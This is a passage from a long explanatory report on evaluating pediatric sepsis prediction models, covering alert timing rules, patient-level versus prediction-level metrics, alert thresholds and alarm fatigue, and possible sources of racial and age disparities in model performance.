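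This is a good reason not to use Phoenix as the alert, but a weaker reason not to grade alerts against it, because a model can predict which children will meet the criteria later. *Predicting pediatric sepsis* (Joseph and Kaplan, 2025) discusses models of this kind that Chanci and colleagues built for intensive care. The best reached an AUROC of 0.98, and the approach predicted sepsis about 19 hours before children fully met the criteria. But the strongest input was another organ failure score, so some of that accuracy may have come from children whose organs were already failing. The work also did not cover emergency departments, where staff have far fewer measurements.

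When a study grades live alerts against Phoenix, it can count a successful alert as a false alarm, because the alert may lead to early antibiotics that keep the child from reaching two points. Researchers can avoid this by running the model silently, although doctors will still prevent some cases on their own. Other false alarms may also identify children who need attention. In the intensive care study, children the models wrongly flagged were about three times as likely to die in the hospital as the study's patients overall.

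The best argument for using Phoenix anyway is that it makes studies comparable. The Hospitalist's *Comparing screening tools for predicting sepsis among children* summarizes a study that ran three screening tools on more than 47,000 patients with suspected infection at one pediatric emergency department and judged each tool by whether the child met Phoenix within 24 hours. qPS4 had the highest sensitivity and gave the earliest warning, a median of 1.9 hours ahead, but its specificity was slightly lower. All three had poor positive predictive value. If each tool's developers had tested it against their own definition, it would be unclear whether qPS4 was better or just had easier cases.

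The Australian and New Zealand researchers also support using Phoenix to compare hospitals, despite their doubts about its value at the bedside. A common definition with known flaws seems better than several incompatible ones, as long as studies also report how many children lacked the relevant tests.

### When an alert comes too late

Whether an alert that appears after treatment has begun counts toward sensitivity depends on the study's timing rule.

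The same model scores can produce different sensitivities, depending on which alerts and which children researchers count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 children have sepsis and the model alerts for 60 of them during their visit, but for 27 of those 60 the first alert comes after a doctor has ordered antibiotics. The sensitivity is 60% if every alert counts and 33% if only alerts before the order count. Researchers could also drop the 27 children from the study on the grounds that the model could not have helped them, which would leave 33 correct alerts among 73 children, or 45%.

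The 33% matches the October 2026 study's figure only because of the numbers chosen here. The study's timing rule and case definition are unconfirmed.

The stricter rule is closer to what a hospital wants to know, but it can exclude useful alerts. A doctor may order an antibiotic for an ear infection without suspecting sepsis, and an alert an hour later could still lead to fluids, blood tests and a stronger drug. The rule can also overstate an alert's value, because an alert one minute before the order gets full credit. Reporting how far ahead of treatment each alert came would avoid both problems.

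A study of adults suggests that the choice of reference time sometimes makes only a modest difference to the result. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's adult model at four US health systems. They measured its warnings first against the time when patients met the definition of sepsis, and then against the earlier time when clinicians first showed that they suspected it by ordering antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. With the earlier reference time, the median warning time fell from 4.2 to 3.2 hours at MetroHealth in Cleveland and from 1.9 to 1.4 hours at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each health system.

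Leaving out patients who become septic early can matter more. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues disregarded scores from the first hour if a patient had no blood count yet, because those scores were unreliable. They therefore excluded anyone who met the definition of sepsis during that time, which removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of each health system's sepsis cases, with the highest share at the University of Michigan. If the patients excluded at Michigan had counted as missed cases, a sensitivity of 60% there would have dropped to about 42%. Excluding them is reasonable for judging the model's predictions, but a hospital deciding how far to rely on its alerts should include them.

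### Judging each patient or each score

The adult model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can have dozens or hundreds of scores. In a patient-level evaluation, researchers judge each patient once, by checking whether any score crossed the threshold before sepsis began. In a prediction-level evaluation, they judge every score separately, by checking whether sepsis followed within a set time.

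Suppose a patient develops sepsis at noon. Between 8:00 and 11:45 the model issues 16 scores, and only the last four are above the threshold, so staff get an hour's warning. At the patient level, the model caught the case, so its sensitivity for this patient is 100%. At the prediction level with a four-hour window, all 16 scores should have been above the threshold but only four were, so its sensitivity is 25%.

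At each health system, Wong and colleagues chose the threshold that gave a patient-level sensitivity of 60%, then used the same threshold to evaluate individual scores with a four-hour window.

| Health system | Median scores per patient | Sensitivity, by patient | Sensitivity, by score | Positive predictive value, by patient | Positive predictive value, by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 93 | 60% | 25% | 13% | 2% |
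| Oregon Health & Science University | 83 | 60% | 42% | 26% | 2% |
| Emory Healthcare | 16 | 60% | 44% | 25% | 4% |
| MetroHealth | 11 | 60% | 37% | 20% | 2% |

The lower sensitivities mean that many of the model's scores in the four hours before sepsis were below the threshold, not that the model missed more patients. The drop in positive predictive value is more worrying for staff, because 96% to 98% of the high scores were not followed by sepsis within four hours. But some of those scores belonged to patients who developed sepsis later, and a hospital wouldn't normally send a new alert for every high score.

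Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a larger gap for the same adult model in 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals. The AUROC was 0.86 when calculated per patient and 0.62 when calculated per prediction, and false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24.

The researchers argue that patient-level evaluation overstates a model's performance because it treats patients with and without sepsis differently. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, which left out any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the whole stay. Those stays had a median length of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so there was little time for a false alarm.

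Tuttle and colleagues also tried muting the model for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do to spare their staff repeated alerts. The AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early, and the muting then blocks the alert that would have come at the right time.

Prediction-level results also have drawbacks, because they depend on the window the researchers choose and penalize a model that gives one useful warning and then no more. Differences in model setup and study methods affect the results too. Wong and colleagues found prediction-level AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 with the four-hour window, far above the Boston study's 0.62. Their health systems had tuned the model to their own patients, while the Boston hospitals used the standard version. The two teams also calculated the AUROC differently,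 and although both say they used the same adult definition of sepsis, the Boston team measured organ failure with a shorter checklist.

The two methods may differ less for children in an emergency department, because most visits are short. If the pediatric model also issued a score every 15 minutes, a child who stayed for four hours would get about 16 scores. That was the median at Emory, where the two sensitivities were closest. But MetroHealth's patients had fewer scores and a wider gap between the sensitivities, so the two methods may still disagree when stays are short.

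## The trade between missed cases and false alarms

A hospital that uses a warning model has to choose an alert threshold. Because sepsis is rare in emergency departments, catching most cases takes a very large number of alerts.

### Predictive value and the threshold

Positive predictive value depends on sensitivity, specificity and *prevalence*, the share of children who have sepsis or will develop it:

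PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The top of the fraction is the share of all children who have sepsis and set off an alert. The bottom is that share plus the share who set off an alert without having sepsis. When prevalence is well under 1%, so few children in the department have sepsis that even a small error rate among those without it can produce more false alarms than correct alerts.

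Researchers often report the *positive likelihood ratio*, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). It measures how many times as likely the model is to flag a child with sepsis as a child without it. Multiplying the odds of sepsis before an alert by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 5 turns odds of 1 to 300 into odds of 1 to 60, so sepsis is much more likely than before the alert but still very unlikely.

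Lowering the threshold catches more cases because some children with sepsis have middling scores, but it also adds false alarms because many more children without sepsis score in the same range. In the earlier table of 1,000 invented children, the 20 who scored 60 or more included three with sepsis, or about seven alerts per case. Lowering the threshold to 30 adds 180 alerts and six cases, or 30 alerts per additional case. Catching the last child would take another 800 alerts. The average number of alerts per case therefore understates how many more alerts it takes to catch the next case.

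### The PECARN models

The PECARN models have unusually detailed public figures on this trade. Elizabeth Alpern and colleagues trained them on 1,604,422 emergency visits from January 2016 to February 2020 and tested them on 719,298 visits from 2021 and 2022, in *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis*. According to *Using machine learning to predict sepsis in kids*, an appraisal on the pediatric medicine website Don't Forget the Bubbles, the study's five health systems had five emergency departments at academic specialist hospitals and three at affiliated community hospitals. The children were between two months and 17 years old, with a median age of 4.7 years.

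The models used data from the first four hours of a visit to predict sepsis over the next 48 hours. A child counted as a case if staff suspected an infection and the child either reached two Phoenix points or died. The researchers excluded children who were already septic, had injuries, died in the emergency department, or moved to a hospital outside the registry.

Don't Forget the Bubbles lists four kinds of input:

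- How urgent the visit seemed, including the triage nurse's rating on the Emergency Severity Index and how the child arrived.
- Weight, pain score, oxygen saturation and vital signs adjusted for age.
- Signs of medical complexity, such as chronic conditions, a central line, a breathing tube in the neck or emergency visits in the past year.
- Age and sex.

Blood tests are not on this list, so missing lab results do not affect these models. The models still depend partly on what staff choose to measure. Oxygen saturation was an important input, and a nurse may not record it for a child who is breathing comfortably. A missing reading can therefore be a valid reason to lower a child's score, but it would not suggest comfortable breathing at a hospital that measures every child. The triage rating also reflects a nurse's judgment, although the models performed about as well without it.

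Gradient tree boosting reached an AUROC of 0.94 and logistic regression 0.92. Good results on visits after the pandemic began suggest that the models remain accurate despite some change in patients and infections. But the test visits came from the same five health systems as the training visits, so the study doesn't establish how the models would perform elsewhere. In an appraisal for the website JournalFeed, Belfer adds that the complexity of the gradient tree boosting model could limit its adoption.

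The models performed similarly across demographic groups, except that the AUROC was higher for children on Medicaid than for those with commercial insurance. In Northwestern University's *AI models predict sepsis in children* (2025), Alpern said the team had evaluated the models to ensure there were no biases, which slightly overstates that result. Similar AUROCs also don't guarantee similar sensitivity, because the same threshold can catch different shares of cases in two groups even if the model ranks patients equally well within each.

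### Two settings for 100,000 visits

The example below is a hypothetical emergency department with 100,000 visits, 370 of which lead to sepsis, matching the prevalence in the PECARN test data. The first column of results uses the better PECARN model's sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 80.7%. The second uses a sensitivity of one third, as in the October 2026 study of Epic's model, and an assumed specificity of 99%, because the study's own figure is unconfirmed.

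| | PECARN model | One-third sensitivity, assumed 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Cases caught | 333 | 123 |
| Cases missed | 37 | 247 |
| False alarms | About 19,200 | About 1,000 |
| Positive predictive value | 1.7% | 11% |
| Alerts per case caught | 59 | 9 |
| Alerts per day, at 200 visits a day | 39 | 2 |

At the first setting, nearly a fifth of all visits set off an alert. In the university's announcement, Alpern said the models identify children who will develop sepsis "without overidentifying those who are not at risk". That claim is hard to reconcile with 58 false alarms for every correct alert. Alpern was more cautious in the Children's Hospital Association article, calling the results "a good start" and saying emergency departments would have to consider workload and alarm fatigue.

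Septic shock is even rarer, at 0.15% of visits. The better models had likelihood ratios for shock of 4.16 to 5.83, so roughly one in every 115 to 160 alerts would be correct.

The second column depends heavily on the assumed specificity. At 95%, the positive predictive value would fall to 2.4%. At about 93%, it would match the PECARN model's 1.7%, but Epic's model would still miss almost seven times as many cases. If the true specificity of Epic's model is below about 93%, the model would be less sensitive than the PECARN model in this calculation, and its alerts would also be less likely to be correct.

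If the two columns were instead two thresholds for a single model, lowering the threshold would catch another 210 children but cause about 18,200 more false alarms, or 87 for each additional case.

### Why the two studies can't be ranked

The table can't show which model is better because the PECARN researchers left out children who were already septic in the first four hours, and the October 2026 study may have included them.

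Including sepsis cases from the first four hours after arrival could leave a model's measured sensitivity almost unchanged or make it much lower. Suppose 100 children at a hospital have sepsis, and 40 of them are early cases. The PECARN rule excludes those 40, so a model that catches 54 of the other 60 has a sensitivity of 90%. If a second study includes all 100 and the model also flags 35 of the early cases, its sensitivity is 89%. But if doctors recognize and treat the 40 early cases before any alert appears, and the study counts only alerts that come before treatment, the model's sensitivity is 54%.

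The excluded children probably include many of the sickest. About 2.2% of the PECARN patients who met the sepsis criteria died, compared with 7.1% of the children who met them within 24 hours in the US data used to develop Phoenix.

The 90% sensitivity also can't be compared directly with the one third. Belfer notes that the PECARN researchers fixed the 90% in advance. They then found the threshold that achieved it and measured how many false alarms resulted. With a high enough threshold, their model would also catch only a third of cases. A fair comparison would run both models on the same visits, with the same definition of sepsis, and count how many cases each catches for the same number of alerts.

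### The case for few alerts

Staff who receive many false alarms can start to ignore alerts, including correct ones, a problem known as *alarm fatigue*. At 200 visits a day, the PECARN setting would produce 39 alerts a day, and about one every day and a half would be correct. If each alert took five minutes to check, staff would spend more than three hours a day on them.

Alarm fatigue can cancel out the benefit of a lower threshold. Suppose staff act on every correct alert at the setting that catches 123 cases. The setting that catches 333 helps more children only if staff act on more than 37% of its correct alerts. At the Louisiana hospital with the old sepsis alert, staff overrode between 64% and 100% of alerts, so they acted on at most 36%. They presumably dismissed false alarms more readily than correct ones, but a hospital can't assume its staff will act on more than 37% of correct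 alerts.

One way to limit the problem is to first decide how many false alarms staff can handle. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department model, not specifically for children, whose developers aimed to catch 80% of cases with no more than 15 false alarms a day. When they tested it on 93,733 visits in 2009 and 2010, it caught 76.4% of cases and raised false alarms for 4.7% of patients without sepsis, which works out to about ten a day. A daily limit is easier for a nurse or manager to judge than a specificity, although the right number depends on the size of the department.

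Hospitals can also suppress some alerts without changing the threshold. *When Fever Hides Fire*, a systematic review of ways to recognize sepsis in children, includes a screening algorithm by Sepanski and colleagues that combined age-adjusted vital signs with suppression rules. Such rules can block useful alerts, as muting apparently did with Epic's adult model in the Boston study.

False alarms can harm children as well as tire staff. If doctors responded to one in ten false alarms with intravenous antibiotics, the PECARN setting would lead to about 1,900 needless treatments per 100,000 visits, compared with about 100 at the other setting. Antibiotics can cause allergic reactions and diarrhea, and their overuse encourages resistant bacteria. Rapid doses of fluid also carry risks. In the Northwestern University announcement, Alpern says one reason to care about false alarms is to avoid aggressively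 treating children who don't need it.

Software might also help doctors decide which children can safely go without antibiotics. *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* describes a study by Velez and colleagues of 5,706 children at six pediatric emergency departments. One of their models predicted which children would get worse after doctors initially withheld antibiotics. Another estimated the chance of a bloodstream infection in children who had received them. Both had negative predictive values above 96%, meaning that more than 96% of the children they rated low-risk did not have the outcome. These values offer limited reassurance because negative predictive value is naturally high for rare outcomes. If 370 of 100,000 children develop sepsis, software that rates every child low-risk is right 99.6% of the time. The researchers also didn't test what happens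 when doctors withhold antibiotics based on a model's prediction.

### The case for many alerts

A missed case can lead to a child's death, whereas a false alarm may take up only a few minutes. About one in ten US children hospitalized with sepsis dies. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* (Zhang, Kirchler and Wang, 2026) cites research in which the risk of death rose by 4% to 7% for each hour antibiotics were delayed. That estimate isn't specific to children, for whom the evidence on timing is weaker.

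The estimate still allows a rough calculation for the 210 extra cases that a lower threshold would catch. If 6% of these children would die even with prompt treatment, which is close to the death rate before the alerts in *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model*, there would be about 13 deaths. If the 4% to 7% is a relative increase, delaying antibiotics by three hours for all 210 children would add 1.6 to 2.8 deaths.

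Spending five minutes on each of the 18,200 additional false alarms would take about 1,500 hours of staff time, or 500 to 1,000 hours for each death prevented. Many hospitals would consider that well worthwhile. The real benefit would be smaller, because staff would recognize many of the 210 children promptly without an alert. The calculation also assumes that staff keep checking carefully and that a false alarm leads only to a quick check. If many false alarms led to blood tests, antibiotics and hospital stays, the case for a low threshold would be much weaker.

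A sensitive model also makes the absence of an alert more informative. Before the model runs, the average child in the 100,000 visits has a 0.37% chance of developing sepsis. At the PECARN setting, a child who sets off no alert has a chance of about 0.05%, or one in 2,200. At a sensitivity of one third and a specificity of 99%, the chance is still 0.25%, or one in 400. A doctor would be wrong to treat the lack of an alert from the second model as an all-clear.

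Some hospitals have accepted very frequent alerts. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar*, 659 of 1,922 children (34.3%) set off a sepsis alert on admission. Another 35 (1.8%) set off no alert even though clinicians suspected sepsis. The researchers take this small number as a sign that the system caught most suspected cases, but that also depends on how many of the 659 children were suspected of having sepsis. If clinicians suspected 35 of them, the alert caught half of the suspected cases, and if they suspected 350, it caught 91%. Clinical suspicion is also a weak test of an alert whose main purpose is to find cases that clinicians haven't suspected.

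### Alerts with two levels

A hospital can respond differently to different scores. In a two-level system, a high score can prompt a huddle, while a middling score leads only to another look at the child. Kentucky Children's two thresholds work roughly this way.

If both settings were used in the 100,000-visit example, about 1,100 children would reach the upper level, including 123 with sepsis. About 18,400 more would reach only the lower level, including 210 with sepsis. At 200 visits a day, staff would hold about two huddles and take a second look at 37 other children each day. The system would flag as many septic children as the low threshold alone, which would require 39 huddles a day.

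The response to the lower level can be modest. The Children's Hospital Association suggests that staff might respond to a flag by watching a child more closely, delaying discharge, giving antibiotics earlier or communicating more clearly with the inpatient team. "This isn't about pushing a button and launching a full sepsis response," Alpern said. PECARN recommends using its models to decide which patients need another examination, rather than to trigger treatment automatically. For a feverish toddler, this could mean a repeat examination an hour later, which many emergency doctors already rely on.

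One prediction model for hospitalized children has two levels. The more sensitive level, "Aware", was meant to keep staff watchful and caught 100% of validation cases. The higher level, "Alert", called for a bedside examination and had a positive predictive value of 14%, or about one correct alert in seven. The developers built and tested the model on 55,980 hospital stays with 793 episodes of sepsis, a rate of 1.4%.

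That rate is almost four times the one in the PECARN emergency visits, which makes a high positive predictive value easier to achieve. With the same likelihood ratio and a prevalence of 0.37%, the higher level's positive predictive value would be about 4%, so about one alert in 25 would be correct. To match the inpatient result, an emergency department would need a more accurate model or a higher threshold, which would miss more cases.

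Using two levels also doesn't make the model better at distinguishing sick children from well ones. In the 100,000-visit example, only 1.1% of children flagged at the lower level have sepsis, so staff could easily learn to ignore those flags. Some might even take a lower-level flag as reassurance that the child hadn't reached the upper level. The inpatient model's developers validated it silently in 2019, which tested its accuracy but not whether nurses would keep responding to lower-level flags after months of mostly false alarms.

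## Why the model may do worse for Black children and children under five

The October 2026 study reported that Epic's model does worse for Black children and for children under five. Hospitals usually apply one alert threshold to every child, and the same threshold can work well for one group and badly for another. It is unconfirmed how large each gap is, whether the study adjusted for hospital or severity of illness, and whether the researchers explained the gaps. Evidence about possible causes has to come from other research.

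"Worse" could mean a lower sensitivity or a lower positive predictive value, and a cause that explains one may not explain the other.

### Small groups

Suppose 60 Black children in a study had sepsis and the model caught 18 of them, a sensitivity of 30%. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval gives:

30% ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 60) = 30% ± 11.6%

The true sensitivity could therefore plausibly be from about 18% to 42%. At the rate in the PECARN visits, finding even 60 cases would require about 17,000 visits by Black children.

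A comparison between two groups is even less certain. If the model caught 84 of 240 other children with sepsis, or 35%, the gap would be five percentage points, with an interval from 18 points worse for Black children to 8 points better. A study would need about 350 cases per group, or roughly 100,000 visits each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 40%.

Researchers who compare many groups will also find some gaps by luck. If no real differences exist, ten independent comparisons have a 40% chance of producing at least one statistically significant result. The October result is more convincing if the researchers planned the comparisons by race and age before they saw the data.

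Children under five made more than half of the PECARN visits. If Epic trained its model on a similar mix of ages, a shortage of young children in the training data probably didn't cause the age gap.

### How one threshold can treat two groups differently

A model can rank children equally well in two groups and still catch far fewer cases in one. In the invented example below, scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Every score in Group B is five points lower than it would be in Group A, and the threshold is 54 for both groups.

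| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without sepsis | 30 | 25 |
| Average score with sepsis | 50 | 45 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 34% | 18% |
| Share of children without sepsis who set off an alert | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The AUROC is the same because it is calculated within each group, and shifting every child's score equally doesn't change their order. But the threshold doesn't change, so a shift of five points nearly halves the sensitivity.

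When the model has low sensitivity for a group, the last row helps distinguish between two problems. If the group also has few false alarms, its scores are probably too low overall. If it has as many false alarms as other groups, the model is worse at telling sick children from well ones in that group. The first problem is much easier to fix. The October study's false alarm rates for each group would help show which problem Epic's model has.

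### Young children

Normal vital signs change quickly in early childhood. *Normal ranges of heart rate and respiratory rate in children from birth to 18 years of age* (Fleming, Thompson and colleagues, 2011) found that the median heart rate peaks at 145 beats per minute at about one month and falls to 113 by the age of two. It also found that the median breathing rate falls from 44 breaths per minute at birth to 26 at two. Blood pressure rises with age, so a mean blood pressure of 46 mm Hg adds a point to a six-year-old's Phoenix score but none to the score of an 18-month-old like Anya.

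If the model ignored age, it would probably catch more cases of sepsis in young children and also raise more false alarms. A toddler's ordinary heart rate is fast by teenage standards, and ordinary blood pressure is low, so toddlers' scores would be too high. Ignoring age could therefore explain a low positive predictive value in children under five, but it is a poor explanation for a low sensitivity.

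Wide age bands are a more plausible cause. The Louisiana hospital's newer rule counts a heart rate above 150 as abnormal for any child under five. Many healthy one-month-olds have rates above 150, so a rule like this gives false alarms for them. It also misses cases among the older children in the band, because a rate of 145 is fast for a four-year-old but doesn't count as abnormal.

A model can also adjust for age correctly and still do badly. Harmless infections speed up young children's hearts so often that a model trained on their visits will give little weight to a fast heart rate at that age. This is right on average, but the few toddlers with sepsis also get low scores, because their vital signs look like those of many children who went home and recovered. This overlap is probably the best explanation for low sensitivity in young children. It is also the hardest problem to fix, because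 the record may not yet contain the information needed to tell the two groups apart.

Blood tests could separate them, but doctors order few for small children who look fairly well. (They do routinely test feverish babies in the first two months.) If Epic's model uses blood results, it has less data on toddlers. But missing tests also affect which children count as cases, and this can make the model's measured performance better.

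Sparse testing can make the model look better for toddlers than it is. Suppose 100 toddlers have sepsis, and the model catches 25 of the 50 who look very ill and 5 of the 50 who don't. Its true sensitivity is 30%. But doctors order the tests that reveal organ failure for all 50 who look very ill and only 20 of the others, so only 70 cases are counted. The model caught about 27 of those, which gives a reported sensitivity of 39%. If the October study used a definition that depends on blood tests, the true gap for young children could be larger than the reported one.

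Unlike older children, young children also can't tell a nurse that they have severe leg pain or feel dizzy, so the nurse has to judge pain and confusion from their behavior. A parent's remark that a child is "not herself" may end up in a free-text note that a model doesn't use. Doctors face the same difficulty, but they can watch the child and question the parent. There seems to be no direct evidence on how much this affects Epic's model.

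### Oxygen readings and darker skin

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a person's blood by shining light through a finger or toe. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, and the device can read too high in people with darker skin. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with direct measurements of adults' arterial blood. When the oximeter read 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

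An overstated reading would lower a child's score in any model that uses oxygen saturation, as the PECARN models do. It is not public whether Epic's model uses it, but even if it does, oximeter bias probably can't explain a large gap by itself. The difference between the two groups of adults was about eight percentage points, and only among readings in a borderline range. An error of a point or two would hardly matter for the many septic children who have healthy lungs and normal oxygen levels.

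The same error can remove children from the count of cases. The Phoenix criteria give a child on breathing support a lung point when the child's oxygen saturation, divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the child is breathing, is less than 292. A child breathing 30% oxygen with a true saturation of 87% has a ratio of 290 and should get a point. If the oximeter reads 91%, the ratio is 303 and the child gets none. Without that point, the child may not count as having sepsis, and a study would then not count a low score from the model as a miss. A study that relies on oximeters for both the score and the definition of sepsis will therefore tend to understate the harm caused by oximeter errors.

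### Testing, records and labels

Staff sometimes treat Black and white children with the same illness differently. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Antibiotic Use for Viral Illness in Emergency Departments* (Goyal, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) found that Black children with viral respiratory infections received antibiotics less often than white children. Antibiotics don't work on viruses, so the Black children got the better care. But the finding shows that the same orders can mean different things in different groups, and sepsis models and definitions, including Phoenix, rely heavily on orders.

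A nurse's triage rating could introduce a similar difference into the score. If nurses rate some children as less urgent than equally sick ones, those children wait longer for their first full set of vital signs, and the model has less data on them until then. The PECARN results suggest that a developer could remove the rating from the model with little loss of performance.

Gaps in past records may also contribute. A model that adds points for a chronic condition or a recent admission will miss conditions that were never diagnosed and earlier care at hospitals with separate records. This would lower scores for children with poorer access to care. However, the PECARN models did better for children on Medicaid, which suggests that this is not a general rule.

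The *labels* used in training may matter most. A label records whether a child in the training data had sepsis, and the model learns to reproduce it. Karandeep Singh, who helped evaluate the first version of Epic's adult model, criticized that model's labels on two grounds. They were based on which cases hospitals had billed as sepsis, and billing practices differ between hospitals, as the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains. They also dated the start of sepsis to when a doctor intervened. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, Singh says Epic had built the model to predict "sepsis that was recognized by clinicians", who sometimes miss it.

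Labels of this kind can lead the model to miss the same cases that doctors miss. Suppose doctors recognized 80 of every 100 septic children in one group and 60 of every 100 in another. The training data would list the missed children as not having sepsis, and the model would learn a risk for the second group that is a quarter lower than it should be, relative to the first. This could happen even if the model didn't know any child's race, as long as some other input, such as the pattern of past visits, differed between the groups. Epic has not made public how it labeled cases for its pediatric model, so this is only a reasonable suspicion based on criticism of the adult model.

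The definition of sepsis used in testing can also create or hide a gap. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* evaluated a locally trained model at one health system in the northeastern United States and found that its accuracy and lead time varied substantially with the definition. Different definitions also identify different children. *When Fever Hides Fire* describes a study of 706 children who had sepsis according to their doctors, a set of consensus criteria or both. Only 301 met both definitions, and agreement ranged from 31% to 85% across world regions. If doctors' diagnoses also differ from the criteria more often for Black children or children under five, a gap found under one definition could shrink or grow under another. Repeating the October comparison with a second definition would be an easy way to check.

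### Severity and hospital

Black children with sepsis may also be at a different stage of illness when they reach the hospital. The Hospitalist reported on research by Michael Stroud and colleagues, who found that the odds of dying from sepsis in the hospital were 2.5 times as high for Black children as for white children, with no significant difference in the treatments they received. If 10% of white children died, those odds would mean that about 22% of comparable Black children did.

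Black children may reach treatment later, when they are sicker. That alone should make their sepsis easier for a model to detect, raising its sensitivity. But it could lower the sensitivity if the study credited only alerts that came before treatment, because doctors treat an obviously ill child at once, leaving less time for an alert. The mortality finding doesn't show what causes the gap in the model's performance, but it makes the gap more serious, since the model appears to help least in a group with a higher risk of death.

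Some of the gap may arise because the model performs differently at different hospitals. Wong and colleagues found that the AUROC of Epic's updated adult model ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems. Suppose the pediatric model has a sensitivity of 45% at one hospital and 25% at another, with no difference by race at either. If 80% of the Black children with sepsis go to the second hospital and 80% of the other children with sepsis go to the first, the pooled sensitivity is 29% for Black children and 41% for other children.

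Such a gap would still put Black families at a disadvantage, but the remedy would be different because the problem would lie in how the second hospital records its data or sets up the alert. Age would also explain some of the racial gap if the Black children with sepsis in the study were younger than the others. Comparing children of the same age within the same hospital would separate these effects, but each group would have very few cases.

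### Equal sensitivity or equal predictive value

A hospital that wants the model to be fair has to decide which measure should be equal across groups. It could choose sensitivity, so that a septic child has the same chance of an alert in every group, or positive predictive value, so that an alert is equally likely to be correct in every group. When sepsis is more common in one group than another, the two measures generally can't both be equal.

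For example, *When Fever Hides Fire* reports that a model Ehwerhemuepha and colleagues tested on 537,837 pediatric emergency visits had a sensitivity of 84.5%, a specificity of 99.0% and a positive predictive value of only 6.31%. Those figures imply that about 0.08% of the visits involved severe sepsis. In a group where severe sepsis was twice as common, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 11.9%, so the model's alerts would be correct almost twice as often even though it detected the same share of cases.

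Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the measures constrain each other. Rearranging the formula for positive predictive value gives:

False alarm rate = sensitivity × [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV]

The false alarm rate here is the share of children without sepsis who set off an alert, or one minus the specificity. If two groups have the same sensitivity and positive predictive value but different prevalence, their false alarm rates must differ. In the example, the rates would have to be 2% in the higher-risk group and 1% in the other, so children without sepsis in the higher-risk group would be twice as likely to face unneeded huddles and blood draws. A hospital can adjust each group's threshold to match one measure, but the others may still differ.

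For a sepsis alert, equal sensitivity seems the better goal as long as missed cases do more harm than false alarms. But sensitivity can be equal across groups and still be too low. If a hospital switched the model off, for example, sensitivity would be zero for every group.

### Possible remedies

The least controversial remedy is to adjust the inputs for age. Instead of a raw heart rate, the software uses the difference from the average for a child of that exact age, which avoids the trouble with wide age bands. Developers can also adjust for fever. A common rule of thumb adds about 10 beats per minute for each degree Celsius, so Anya's fever would account for about 30 of her 165 beats per minute. But this can overcorrect, because if Anya has sepsis, some of the beats subtracted for fever are an early sign of failing circulation. The adjustment also wouldn't help if Epic already makes it,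 and whether it does is not public.

More accurate oximeters would reduce errors in the oxygen readings themselves, which would help doctors as well as the software. They would have to work well on small, moving fingers and toes, and hospitals would have to replace a lot of equipment. Having the software correct readings by race is a poor substitute, because skin color varies widely among people who share the same racial label.

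Setting a different threshold for each group is a more direct fix. In the earlier example, lowering Group B's threshold from 54 to 49 would give it the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as Group A. The match is exact only because Group B's scores were all too low by the same amount. If Group B's children without sepsis instead averaged 30, like Group A's, and those with sepsis averaged 45, a threshold of 49 would again raise the sensitivity to 34%. But 2.9% of the children without sepsis would set off an alert, compared with 0.8% in Group A, or about 290 false alarms instead of 80 among 10,000 visits.

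Thresholds that vary by race are much harder to defend than thresholds that vary by age, which raise few objections because doctors already use different cut-offs for infants and teenagers. Hospital records of race are often incomplete or wrong, many children belong to more than one group, and race is a poor proxy for the things that may distort the score, such as skin tone or missing records. Race-based thresholds could also conflict with anti-discrimination rules. A hospital with 60 cases in a group would be basing its threshold for that group largely on random variation.

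A hospital could lower the threshold for everyone instead of sorting children by race, perhaps by adding a second, milder alert level like the one in *Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Children*. A threshold of 49 for both of the original groups would raise sensitivity from 34% to 54% in Group A and from 18% to 34% in Group B. The model would catch more septic children in both groups, but the gap in sensitivity would widen from 16 points to about 20. Someone who cares mainly about missed cases should still prefer this to leaving the threshold alone, provided staff can handle the extra alerts.

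Retraining is the most thorough remedy, and changing the outcome the model is trained to predict may do more good than adding data. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's costs as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the software underestimated how sick Black patients were. When the researchers trained a model to predict the number of active chronic conditions instead, Black patients' share of the highest-risk group rose from about 14% to 27%.

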